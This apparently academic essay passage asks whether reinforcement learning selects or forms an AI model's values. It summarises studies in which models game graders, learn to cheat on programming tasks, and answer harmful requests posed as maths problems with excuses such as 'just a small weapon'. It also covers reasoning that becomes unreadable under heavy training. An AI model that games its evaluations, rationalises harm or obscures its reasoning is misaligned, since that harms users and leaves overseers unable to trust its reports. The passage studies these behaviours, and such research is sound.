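The experiments on insecure code and cheating allow two readings. According to the selection reading, the base model already contained hostile, devious and exam-gaming characters, and training moved the Assistant towards one of them. The feature that Wang's team found supports this, and so does the speed of the change, since a few thousand programs are very little material for learning a whole outlook. According to the formation reading, training gave the model a new disposition, built from pieces of old characters. The growth of grader-pleasing during o3's reinforcement learning fits this reading, though the base model could already have learned such behaviour from the many people in its training text who write whatever the examiner wants.

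In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when reward works against a character that developers have deliberately built into a model. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution with five rules, including rules to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. Two other rules, preferences for certain cheeses and for America, served as markers because the original model had neither preference. After this training, the model almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

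They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with the trained character had reached 60% by then and caught up by 120 steps. Even this delay may have had little to do with values, since a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm was about as slow to change.

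The trained character partly persisted. Before 92% of harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as a standard optimisation problem. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the character-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks, but still cheated less than the original model on written tasks of a different kind. Their preference for America often faded, although neither kind of reward discouraged it.

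This result is hard to explain with a simple version of selection. If reward had replaced the Assistant with a character who doesn't mind causing harm, that character would have had no need for excuses. A defender can reply that people who break their own rules and explain it away are common in life and in fiction, so the training may have selected such a character. That may be right, but if a character can be found to fit every result, the theory predicts very little. To avoid the circularity of Thorndike's satisfying states, its supporters have to name the character before they see the behaviour. The formation reading explains the result more directly. On this reading, reward built a new response to mathematical wording, and the model's older habit of consulting its rules then produced a justification for it.

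A 2026 post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, argues that enough reinforcement learning will make a model stop behaving like any human-like character. Its example is a model that has learned to predict rude Larry, polite Bob and clever, honest Alice. Fine-tuning on good examples moves the model away from Larry and towards the other two. Weak reinforcement learning may look the same. But reward favours whatever strategy scores best, so strong reinforcement learning should eventually find strategies that none of the three would use. If training were only choosing among people, the model's written reasoning should still read like a person's. The post's main evidence is that this reasoning can become less readable and less faithful under heavy reinforcement learning.

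The conclusion goes further than this evidence. If training scores only the final answer, nothing keeps the reasoning readable, and it can drift into private shorthand while the model's aims stay the same, just as a mathematician's rough notes may be unreadable to anyone else. Still, the general point is sound, and Marks and colleagues largely accept it. AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, pursued victory without any character to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training will give models more opportunity to develop aims outside any persona. Their impression, which they have not measured, is that their theory predicted models' behaviour no worse during 2025, even though post-training grew a great deal that year.

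The most direct way to test whether training instils values or selects among them is to change the characters in the pretraining text. In 2026 Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to pretraining made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better, so the available characters matter. A more decisive experiment would remove most examples of some type, such as people who game their examiners, and then apply the same reinforcement learning. If the model learned to please its graders just as fast, training probably formed that tendency rather than selected it. Nobody could remove every such person from trillions of words, but small models with fully controlled pretraining text would be a good start.

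Researchers can also look at which traits appear together. If training selects a character the model learned from text, the character's other usual traits should appear too. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were still the nineteenth century. If reward formed the disposition instead, the traits should follow the details of the reward, and might include combinations that no writer would put in one person.

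If training selects among existing values, the resulting behaviour should depend on features the model had before training. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) gives a small example, in which reinforcement learning on mazes strengthened a direction in Qwen3-4B's activity that relates to good and bad outcomes. Researchers could measure this direction before the training, so the training seems to have strengthened something the model already had. But this was one training run on one small model, and a learned preference for maze exits is barely a value. For emergent misalignment or grader-pleasing, researchers could remove the pre-existing character features from the trained model. The behaviour would disappear if it depended on those features, and if it survived, training had probably built another route to it.

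Finally, they could prompt a base model with a description of an exam-gaming assistant and run Højmark and colleagues' test on it. If the prompt alone made the model as sensitive to the grader as the late copy of o3, then reinforcement learning need only have selected a character the base model could already produce. A failure would be harder to interpret, because another prompt might have worked.
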